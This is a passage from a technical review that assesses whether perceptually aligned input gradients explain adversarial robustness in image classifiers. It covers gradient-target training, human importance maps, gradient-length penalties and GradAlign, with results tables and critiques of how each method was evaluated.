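Noack and colleagues ran the teacher experiment with the most controls. Their theoretical case starts from the Jacobian J, the matrix that holds the gradient of every class's probability. Its singular value decomposition splits image space into perpendicular directions, and each singular value is the factor by which J amplifies a small change along one of them. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the probabilities by ‖Jδ‖, and the attack succeeds only if this exceeds a threshold that depends on the image. The change has an upper bound:

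‖Jδ‖ ≤ ‖s‖ ‖δ‖ cos(s, |Vᵀδ|)

Here s is the vector of singular values, and |Vᵀδ| gives how much of δ lies along each corresponding direction. The defender wants a small ‖s‖, which a length penalty provides, and a small cosine between the two vectors. The attacker can still choose a δ that raises the cosine to 1, but an accurate network has to amplify some directions more than others. Noack and colleagues conjecture that the network should use its limited ‖s‖ to amplify features that people understand and that attacks can't easily change.

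The bound doesn't support this conjecture. The exact worst-case change is ‖δ‖ times the largest singular value of J, which has at most nine non-zero singular values when there are ten classes. If all nine equal 1, ‖s‖ is 3 and the worst-case change is ‖δ‖. A single singular value of 3 gives the same ‖s‖ but a worst-case change of 3‖δ‖. Concentrating the sensitivity therefore makes a network easier to attack unless it also improves the margins on clean images. The algebra also can't show whether people would recognise the amplified directions, which only an experiment can test.

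The experiment adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. Noack and colleagues call the method Interpretation Regularization:

L_total = L(x, y) − λ_d cos(∇ₓz_y, I(x)) + λ_m ‖∇ₓz_y‖

The first new term turns the correct class's logit gradient towards a target I(x), and the second keeps that gradient's norm small. The targets come from teacher models adversarially trained against L2 attacks. One version uses the teacher's plain logit gradient. The other averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), then sets values within one standard deviation of the mean to zero. On a handwritten 3, the remaining negative values mark missing strokes that would turn it into a 6 or an 8.

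As controls, Noack and colleagues used targets from ordinary teachers and robust SmoothGrad targets with randomly shuffled pixels. They compared all of these with Jacobian regularization, which penalises the length of every logit gradient and has no target. The robust accuracies below are for 40-step PGD with L-infinity perturbations.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST 0.2 | MNIST 0.25 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 4/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
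|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50% | 9.32% | 3.57% | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian regularization | 98.12% | 60.58% | 29.41% | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Ordinary teacher, plain | 98.05% | 50.20% | 23.71% | 81.43% | 16.69% | 0.40% |
| Ordinary teacher, SmoothGrad | 98.04% | 55.98% | 28.70% | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust teacher, SmoothGrad, shuffled | 97.28% | 54.36% | 26.26% | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
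| Robust teacher, plain | 98.12% | 64.03% | 37.90% | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
| Robust teacher, SmoothGrad | 98.18% | 66.92% | 41.22% | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| The robust teacher itself | 99.39% | 73.01% | 32.07% | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

On CIFAR-10, the shuffled and intact SmoothGrad targets led to almost identical clean accuracy, which makes them easy to compare. Against perturbations of 4/255, the shuffled targets produced about 62% of the intact targets' gain over ordinary training. This share of the gain can't depend on a recognisable pattern and probably comes from the length penalty. At 8/255, the shuffled targets produced only 13% of the gain, so the pattern mattered much more against the larger perturbation.

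Differences in gradient length don't easily explain the rest. Jacobian regularization gave shorter gradients than Interpretation Regularization on both data sets, yet the students of robust teachers did better under every attack. In a further MNIST test, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of each target's pixels. More shuffling lowered robust accuracy even though it also shortened the gradients. This is the best evidence so far that direction matters separately from length, but they measured the gradients of the logits, while the distance to the boundary depends on the gap between logits and the gradient of that gap. A network that has to fit unpredictable noise might have shorter gradients but logit gaps that shrink even more. Shuffling also destroys both a target's smoothness and its meaning, and they didn't test smooth but meaningless targets.

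Noack and colleagues argue that the method does more than copy a robust teacher, because SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain ones and some students outperformed their teachers. But before thresholding, SmoothGrad targets are the gradients of a smoothed version of the teacher, which may be more robust than the original. Outperforming the teacher isn't decisive either, because a student trained on shuffled targets also did so. At an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST, it scored 7.58%, compared with 5.46% for the teacher and 11.52% for the best student. The teacher had also trained only against L2 attacks.

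On CIFAR-10, the students gained only part of their teachers' robustness. A second teacher, trained at an L2 radius of 320/255, had 58.29% accuracy at that radius, and its best student had 12.56%. These figures may be too high, because Noack and colleagues used only PGD and averaged the accuracy over three restarts. A stricter test counts an image as robust only if every restart fails. JARN's similar score collapsed under longer attacks, which is a reason not to rely on the 14.25% here.

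### Teachers from another data set

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, made copying less likely by using teachers from other data sets. They took an adversarially trained network, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer on the student's task. The student then learned from unattacked images with the loss

L + λ_adv L_adv + λ_diff ‖g_student − g_teacher‖²

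where both g's are loss gradients. L_adv comes from a discriminator that tries to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's, much as JARN's discriminator compared gradients with photographs. Since the method uses the loss gradient, a student can't satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD at 8/255. The "fine-tuned" rows are for robust networks trained on the other data set, with the last layer retrained.

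| Network | Clean images | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, fine-tuned | 33.4% | 0.44% | 0.12% | – |
| Student of an MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet network, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 33.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Student, images resized for the teacher | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student, learned upscaling for the teacher | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
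| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The MNIST result is remarkable if it is real, because a network trained on handwritten digits has almost no robustness on colour photographs for the student to copy. But the student's accuracy was still falling quickly, from 56.9% at 10 attack steps to 43.5% at 20, and Chan and colleagues report no attack on it beyond 20 steps. The student with learned upscaling declined similarly and ended at 18.7%. Another student, whose teacher received images padded at random positions, kept 35.8% under a one-step attack and 37.6% under 100 steps. Higher accuracy under the longer attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, and Chan and colleagues used no black-box attacks to check for it.

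The result for the student with resized images is more credible, because the student's accuracy had nearly levelled off by 100 steps. It kept 48% of its correct answers, compared with 29% for the fine-tuned Tiny ImageNet network, so it did more than copy that network. But its targets came from adversarially trained layers, and λ_diff rewards matching their length as well as their direction. The student may therefore have learned short, smooth gradients from the teacher, and the appearance of those gradients may have mattered little.

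An ablation on CIFAR-100 gives some evidence that the appearance of gradients matters for robustness. With a CIFAR-10 teacher, the full method reached 21.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. It reached 16.0% without the distance term but only 3.9% without the discriminator, so matching gradients value by value did little on its own. However, the discriminator lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 62.4%, and JARN used a similar discriminator without becoming robust.

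### Explanations that stay stable under attack

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose explanations change as little as possible when an attacker perturbs the image. The explanations are class activation maps (CAMs), coarse maps of how much each region contributes to a class's logit. The method uses no teacher or target picture, and its loss does not include input gradients.

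The values in a CAM add up to the logit, apart from a scaling factor, which leads to a short proof. If an attack changes the prediction from y to y′, the gap between their logits must fall from a positive number to zero or below. The changes in the two logits must then add up to at least the original gap. A map can't change by less than its total does, so with I(x, k) for the map of class k and x′ for the attacked image,

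½ (‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁) ≥ ½ (z_y(x) − z_y′(x))

The double bars with subscript 1 add up the absolute differences. If the left side stays below the right side for every allowed perturbation and every rival class, no attack can succeed. This guarantee depends on stable logits and doesn't require the maps to be meaningful. For example, dividing each logit equally among all the pixels would produce a blank map, and the inequality would still hold.

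Training perturbs each image and penalises the resulting change in the maps. One version, Int, searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. The other, Int2, searches for the one that maximises the classification loss, so the perturbed image is an ordinary adversarial example. Both versions compute the cross-entropy loss on clean images only, but the perturbed images still influence the weights through the penalty, so the method is partly a form of adversarial training.

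On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Int had 27.0% accuracy under 200-step PGD and Int2 had 29.0%, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. That baseline is very weak, and Boopathy and colleagues tested only 200 images. On MNIST at 0.3, adversarial training did better, with 89.0% against 79.0% for Int and 84.5% for Int2. When they penalised changes only in the correct class's map, Int's MNIST accuracy fell to 12.5%. Evidently, a network can keep that map stable while another class's logit rises.

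Boopathy and colleagues also visualised the internal features of networks trained with Int and Int2, and found that they looked much like those of adversarially trained networks. Neither method specifies what the features should look like, so stability under attack was enough to produce the resemblance.

### Human importance maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) took its training targets from people. In an online game called ClickMe, players select the parts of an object that they consider important, and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts. In the resulting maps, each pixel's value is the probability that a player selected it. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet images and concentrate on features such as animals' faces and the wheels of cars. Using a network as the guesser may have influenced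 what people clicked, but the maps never passed through an adversarially trained network. If training on them made a model robust, the model could not have copied that robustness from such a network.

Fel and colleagues call their method the neural harmonizer. It adds this term to the usual training loss:

λ Σᵢ ‖N(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − N(Pᵢ(m))⁺‖

Here g is the network's gradient map and m is the human map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to level i of a series of coarser versions, N rescales it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Like the cosine alignment loss, this loss ignores the gradient's length.

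The method aligns networks with people. For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Agreement is expressed as a percentage of the rank correlation between people, which is 0.66, so the transformer's final correlation with people was about 0.48.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) then attacked harmonized networks in *Adversarial Alignment*. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they used PGD with a binary search to find the smallest L2 perturbation that changed each prediction. The perturbation averaged 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, which was much less accurate on clean images. They conclude that harmonization improves robustness but call it a partial solution.

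The test is too weak to establish that. Each attack had only three steps, which can greatly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, especially for networks whose loss is sharply curved. Linsley and colleagues also trained the harmonized networks with smoothed labels, which in the experiments of Ma and colleagues made a network look robust to PGD when it wasn't. Controls with the same training recipe would address this, but the ones Linsley and colleagues describe cover four other architectures, not ResNet-50. A slower and stronger attack gave broadly similar rankings for 100 networks from their general collection, which supports the three-step results for ordinary networks but less so for harmonized ones. Linsley and colleagues report distances but not robust accuracy, so it is also unclear how the harmonized network would do at a standard radius.

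They also found that successful attacks on harmonized networks changed the features people use, such as a monkey's face, and suggest that people would notice such attacks more easily. However, PGD follows the gradient, so moving the gradient onto the face almost guarantees that the attack will change the face, and that change can still be too small to see.

### What human maps leave out

A click map shows where to look, but it has no sign, so it can't indicate whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. It also has no colour, since it has one value per pixel where the image has three. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network without regard to sign and it was fragile, which suggests that the missing sign is a serious gap. The harmonizer's blurring may help, since rapidly alternating signs cancel out in a blurred map. But the harmonizer also replaces negative values with zero,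 so at each level its loss treats a strongly negative gradient just like an unimportant one.

Each map also describes only the class in the image, so a click map of a frog contains nothing about horses. A network could therefore match the map by adding the same function to every logit, which leaves every prediction unchanged. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), a paper on training with human maps, describes a similar problem with CAMs, citing earlier work in which networks learned persuasive but misleading maps for the correct class without losing accuracy. If training on human maps failed to produce robustness, then, the maps might be the reason, and alignment might still cause robustness.

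Cruder annotations have added very little robustness. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used bounding boxes and object outlines to imitate attacks. They shifted each colour value by 8/255, at random early in training, and later lowered the values inside the object and raised those outside it. Training with boxes raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 1.04% to 9.79% under five-step PGD with an L-infinity radius of only 1/255. Training with random noise gave 9.45%, so the boxes added almost nothing.

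Mangla and colleagues also replaced the annotations with maps from teacher networks. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, detailed maps from a robust ResNet-10 gave 63.33%, slightly above the 61.23% from noise, while maps from an ordinary ResNet-10 gave only 10.87%, so the student seems to have copied its teacher's robustness. On CIFAR-100, though, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary teacher gave 39.22%, close to the 40.01% from a robust teacher and above the 33.15% from noise. A smoother map seems to have mattered more there than a robust teacher.

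### Conflicting results for saliency-guided training

Saliency-guided training makes gradient maps cleaner without giving them a target to match. At each step it ranks the pixels by the network's gradient, replaces the lowest-ranked ones with random values, and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. This makes the network even less sensitive to the low-ranked pixels, whether or not people would consider them important.

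Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, found that clearer saliency maps did not come with robustness. Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite. On MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.2, their network's accuracy under PGD rose from 16.36% to 49.08%. They didn't control for the random values, which are a form of noise training, or use AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained baseline scored 8.33%, worse than ordinary training, probably because it used one-step attacks. In Noack and colleagues' experiments, a different MNIST network with shuffled targets reached 54.36% at the same radius, so accuracy near 49% doesn't require meaningful gradients. Karkehabadi's null result is a reason not to assume that clearer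 maps bring robustness, but it is limited evidence about human alignment because the training uses no human judgements.

Most work with human maps has had other aims. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reports that penalising a network for using regions people ignore helps it generalise from less data, for example when detecting synthetic faces or abnormal chest X-rays. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) use importance maps during adversarial training to remove the attack from regions that an annotator marked. The network can then keep using fragile features in those regions, which improves its clean accuracy while it stays fairly robust. Some features in the regions people consider meaningful are both predictive and fragile, which is a reason to doubt that training a network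 to focus on those regions will make it robust.

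## Making gradients small or locally constant

A penalty on the length of the input gradient doesn't specify what pattern the gradient should have. If the penalty makes a classifier robust and the gradients also come to resemble the object, small gradients may be the cause of both. A related penalty only discourages the gradient from changing between nearby points. Researchers also call this "gradient alignment", although it is unrelated to perceptual alignment.

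### How a gradient's length limits an attack

Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in 1991, long before research on adversarial examples in neural networks. They wanted networks to react less to small changes in the input, which they expected to improve accuracy on new data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, which gives the loss gradient.
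3. Add the gradient's length, times a constant, to the loss.
4. Backpropagate a second time, through all of the above, to find how each weight affects the total.

The same penalty limits attacks, at least to first order. Let g be the loss gradient. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all colour values. In an L-infinity ball, the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε with the same sign as gᵢ, so every colour value adds ε|gᵢ|:

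largest rise in the loss ≈ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

In an L2 ball, the largest rise comes from a perturbation along g and equals ε‖g‖₂. In general, the rise is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g · δ over all perturbations of size 1. The L1 norm is dual to L-infinity, and the L2 norm is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this result, which implies that a defence against L-infinity attacks should penalise the gradient's L1 norm.

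The L1 and L2 norms can differ greatly for images. If the gradient has size 0.001 at each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, its L2 norm is 0.39 but its L1 norm is 150.5, and an L-infinity attack of 4/255 raises the loss by about 2.4. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 4/255 would typically change the loss by only 0.006, because most of the effects cancel.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that in most standard architectures, before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the network's first-order vulnerability. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after training, but stronger regularization weakened it.

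The derivation also connects length penalties to adversarial training. The perturbation with δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) is a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If a network trains equally on clean images and FGSM-attacked copies, its average loss to first order is L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. So an L1 penalty penalises an estimate of how much an attack would increase the loss, without using any attacked images.

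### Why length penalties had a poor reputation

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed penalising the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient as a defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the logit gradients of all the classes instead. Their penalty uses the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of those gradients. The gap gradient between any two classes is at most √2 ‖J‖_F long, so the first-order distance to the boundary satisfies

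d(x) ≥ (smallest logit gap) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

This penalty is harder to satisfy trivially than a loss that compares logit gradients with a picture. The sum of the logit gradients' squared lengths splits into one part that depends on their average and another that depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same function to every logit can remove the first part, but the second falls only if those differences get shorter, which is what robustness requires if the gaps between logits stay the same size.

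Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained the network normally, then continued training with the penalty. They reported good results against FGSM and two other early attacks, but didn't test against PGD.

A small gradient can also be misleading. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived a condition that shows what else is necessary for a guarantee. Let m(x) be the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class. No perturbation smaller than ε changes the prediction if

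m(x) ≥ ε‖∇ₓm(x)‖* + ω(ε)

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear estimate for perturbations up to that size. The gap must be large, the gradient small and the function nearly linear.

Shrinking the gradient does not make a classifier more robust if the gap shrinks with it. Finlay and Oberman give the example of one form of defensive distillation, an early defence that made the network's outputs less sensitive by making its predictions less certain. A network with ReLU units can also have a small gradient at an image while its output changes sharply a short distance away.

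The loss gradient can also be tiny because the network is very confident. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average L1 norm was 3,013, but it was 0.030 on the 0.25% of images for which a ten-step PGD attack failed. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, so these images also had adversarial examples, which PGD missed because the gradients were so small.

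By 2019, according to Finlay and Oberman, the evidence for length penalties was mixed, and researchers had become sceptical of defences based on small gradients because several had turned out to rely on masking. They nevertheless argued that the penalty could compete with adversarial training. To avoid the cost of double backpropagation, they estimated the gradient's length from the change in loss over a short step along the gradient:

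‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + sd) − L(x)) / s)²

where d is the gradient scaled to length 1 and s is the size of the step. This let them train ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues still described earlier work on length penalties as inconclusive or weak on large data sets.

### A length penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then applied a simple L1 penalty to a Swin Transformer, the same kind of network they used for the edge target. They minimised

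0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts ε to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. The penalty is therefore 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an L-infinity attack would raise the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around each image, adversarial training would minimise the same two terms with equal weights.

All the robust accuracies in this table are from AutoAttack under L-infinity perturbations.

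| Training | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Length penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (3-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the standard radius, without using any attacked images. Increasing its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A training step with the penalty took 1.85 seconds, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training, while natural training took 0.75 seconds.

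Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over earlier work to the network's activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside its units. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, which have similar shapes but no sharp corner. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version with both methods. Robust accuracy is again measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

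| Activation | Length penalty, clean / robust | Adversarial training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Smooth activations barely mattered for adversarial training but were decisive for the penalty on gradient length. The proposed explanation is that training on a gradient requires differentiating it, and a ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

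A network with a single hidden unit shows what goes wrong. If its output is w₂φ(w₁x), where φ is the activation function, the input gradient is w₁w₂φ′(w₁x). The second backpropagation differentiates this with respect to w₁:

w₂φ′(w₁x) + w₁w₂x φ″(w₁x)

The second term measures how changing the weight changes the unit's slope. For a ReLU, φ″ is zero except at the corner, where it is undefined, so this term disappears. The penalty can then shrink weights but doesn't account for how close a unit is to switching. This might be why the ReLU network lost so much clean accuracy. GeLU and SiLU have nonzero second derivatives, so the term remains.

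Besides smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that they needed an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate, without which training could collapse. Earlier failures may therefore be partly due to how researchers trained the networks, rather than to a limit on what small gradients can achieve.

### Checks for gradient masking

Since this method shrinks the very gradient that PGD follows, masking is an obvious concern. AutoAttack reduces that concern because several of its attacks don't use the cross-entropy loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran several further checks on the Swin Transformer:

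- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's white-box attacks raised the attack success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Adding two more attacks to AutoAttack raised it by 0.08 points.
- Images that fooled the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.59%, while a direct 100-step PGD attack left it at about 54%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

These results are very different from JARN's, whose accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. An attack designed for networks with short gradients might still succeed somewhat more often, but masking probably doesn't account for most of the 51.58%.

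A different weakness of the penalty is that it acts only at the training images. At clean validation images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks were almost indistinguishable. Both had loss gradients with an average L2 norm of 0.31. The largest curvature of the loss averaged 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about a million for the natural network. So the penalty also greatly reduced the curvature, although it contains no curvature term.

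The two networks differed more as images moved in the direction of an attack. The penalised network's gradient grew faster and its loss became more curved. Its average linearity error, measured between random points in the L-infinity ball, was about 2.3 times as large as the other network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images. Similarly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found much larger gradients on test images than on training images.

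### Edge-like gradients without an edge target

The penalised network's gradients also became perceptually aligned, at least by the edge measure. Its logit gradient scored +0.56, the same as the adversarially trained network's, and the two networks' gradients looked alike when displayed as images. The training objective has no term for edges and doesn't require neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients.

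This is important evidence about causation because the experimenters directly controlled only the gradients' length. By the first-order estimate, shorter gradients should also directly improve robustness, whatever they look like. The simplest reading is that the penalty produced both robustness and alignment. Some of the robustness may still have come through the alignment, since the experiment didn't hold the gradients' pattern fixed while changing their length.

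Gradient-length penalties were also associated with more recognisable gradients in Srinivas and Fleuret's networks and with better alignment in Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet networks. Short gradients may also have contributed to the patterns Kaur and colleagues found in their smoothing experiments. Their base network was trained with Gaussian noise, which Finlay and Oberman note is equivalent to penalising the squared L2 norm of the gradient.

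A plausible reason is that, among classifiers with the same outputs on the data, the one with the shortest gradient has no gradient component in directions in which the data don't vary, as in the linear example. However, the edge correlation ignores sign and class, so it can't show that the two robust networks use the same features. Their gradients also differed in that the adversarially trained network had more values close to zero, almost entirely in the green colour channel. Doubling the penalty on the green channel lowered robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

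Methods with perceptual targets should also be compared with these results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the length penalty to train an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which reached 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Ganz and colleagues' best ResNet-18, trained with score-based gradients, had similar clean accuracy (78.56%) but only 23.97% under the same attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalty suits L-infinity attacks and its network trained for 300 epochs instead of 100. But it gives no evidence that perceptual targets are necessary for robustness to these attacks, or that they are the best way to achieve it.

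It also weakens two earlier comparisons in which perceptual targets beat a length penalty. With a length penalty, Chan and colleagues' network had 0% accuracy at 8/255 under 10-step PGD, and Noack and colleagues' had 2.51% under 40 steps. The later CIFAR-10 network had 46.66% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts. Its clean accuracy was much lower than in either earlier test, so part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty. Still, the length penalties that JARN and the students of robust teachers outperformed were far from the best possible. Noack and colleagues' shuffling experiment is still evidence that direction matters, but it doesn't show that a good target would improve a well-tuned length penalty.

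### When neighbouring gradients disagree

To first order, FGSM training should have much the same effect as an L1 penalty. In practice, it can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with FGSM, its accuracy at epoch 57 was 52% under FGSM attacks but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point in the surrounding ball fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image became almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

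FGSM takes one large step, so training measures the loss only at the end of that step. The network can learn to make the loss low there while the loss stays high elsewhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with only four convolutional filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and removing it raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

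Their remedy, GradAlign, adds this penalty to FGSM training:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is random noise within the L-infinity ball. The penalty compares two gradients of the same network and doesn't require either to resemble anything. It also ignores their lengths. The table compares it with two other penalties, each combined with FGSM training. One is the squared L2 norm of the gradient. The other is the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which penalises the squared length of the difference between the gradients at the clean and attacked images. The accuracies are for 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the radius used in training, and are averages over five runs.

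| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.02% | 0% |
| FGSM with length penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with curvature penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Adversarial training (10-step PGD) | 50.04% | 33.24% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at the smaller radius. At the larger one, results with the length penalty varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The GradAlign network kept 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so the gain wasn't due to gradient masking.

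But GradAlign didn't significantly improve robustness by itself when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with only the penalty and no attacked images. This is because a classifier can have zero penalty and still be fragile. For example, a linear classifier has the same logit gradients at every input, and if it has two classes, the direction of its loss gradient is also the same, so its penalty is zero. Small perturbations can still fool it if its weight vector is long compared with the gap between its logits.

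Local constancy matters for robustness because it makes the first-order estimate reliable. If the loss gradient is constant throughout the ball, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, and the loss rises by exactly ε‖g‖₁. Training against FGSM, or penalising that norm, then controls the true worst case. Constancy makes other defences work better, but the gradient's length determines how much the attack raises the loss. The cosine measures only changes in direction, and a gradient can keep its direction while growing much longer.

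Perceptual alignment is separate from local constancy. A linear classifier whose weights look like static has the same gradient everywhere, but that gradient also looks like static. The rippled classifier described earlier has a perfectly aligned gradient at every data point, but the gradient changes completely a tiny distance away. Adversarially trained networks often have both properties. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) used the agreement between nearby gradients to distinguish these networks from ordinary ones, although its threshold misclassified two of four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

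### GradAlign in 2026

GradAlign compares two gradients and needs double backpropagation, which makes FGSM training about three times slower, a serious drawback for a method meant to make adversarial training faster. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared GradAlign with about twenty other training methods, using the same networks and training settings. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and total training time for four of these methods. N-FGSM adds random noise from a wider range than the attack allows before its single step, and LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training.

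| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s | 17.87% | 35,944 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 18.79% | 8,163 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 19.88% | 11,463 s |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 19.77% | 28,573 s |

On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step adversarial training and was less robust. On CIFAR-10, adding noise matched GradAlign in about a third of the time. There is little reason to use GradAlign on these data sets, though its underlying idea is still in use.

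*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient agreement as a warning signal. Its measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the loss gradient used to create an attack and the loss gradient at the attacked image. This adds almost no computation, because one-step training already computes nearly everything it needs. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

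Their training method, SORA, uses a closely related measure to choose the size of the attack step, taking smaller steps when the loss is less linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. The faster alternatives to GradAlign can therefore still collapse on data sets where the loss is less linear.

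## How closely alignment and robustness go together across models

Researchers can also measure alignment and robustness in existing networks, without training any to have particular gradients. These comparisons can't establish which property produces the other, but they can reveal networks that have only one of them.

### Adversarial training with very small perturbations

Adversarial training can produce aligned gradients without producing much robustness at the usual perturbation sizes. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) trained networks against attacks whose perturbations were kept small. The networks weren't highly robust, but their gradients were perceptually aligned and their accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted such networks for purposes other than robustness, such as locating an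 object in a photograph when the training labels only name it.

How robust such networks look depends on the attack radius. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked five versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50-step PGD at an L2 radius of 2, using only images that every network in the comparison classified correctly.

| L2 radius in training | Accuracy under attack at radius 2 |
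|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.04% |
| 0.25 | 24.88% |
| 0.5 | 54.66% |
| 1.0 | 71.19% |

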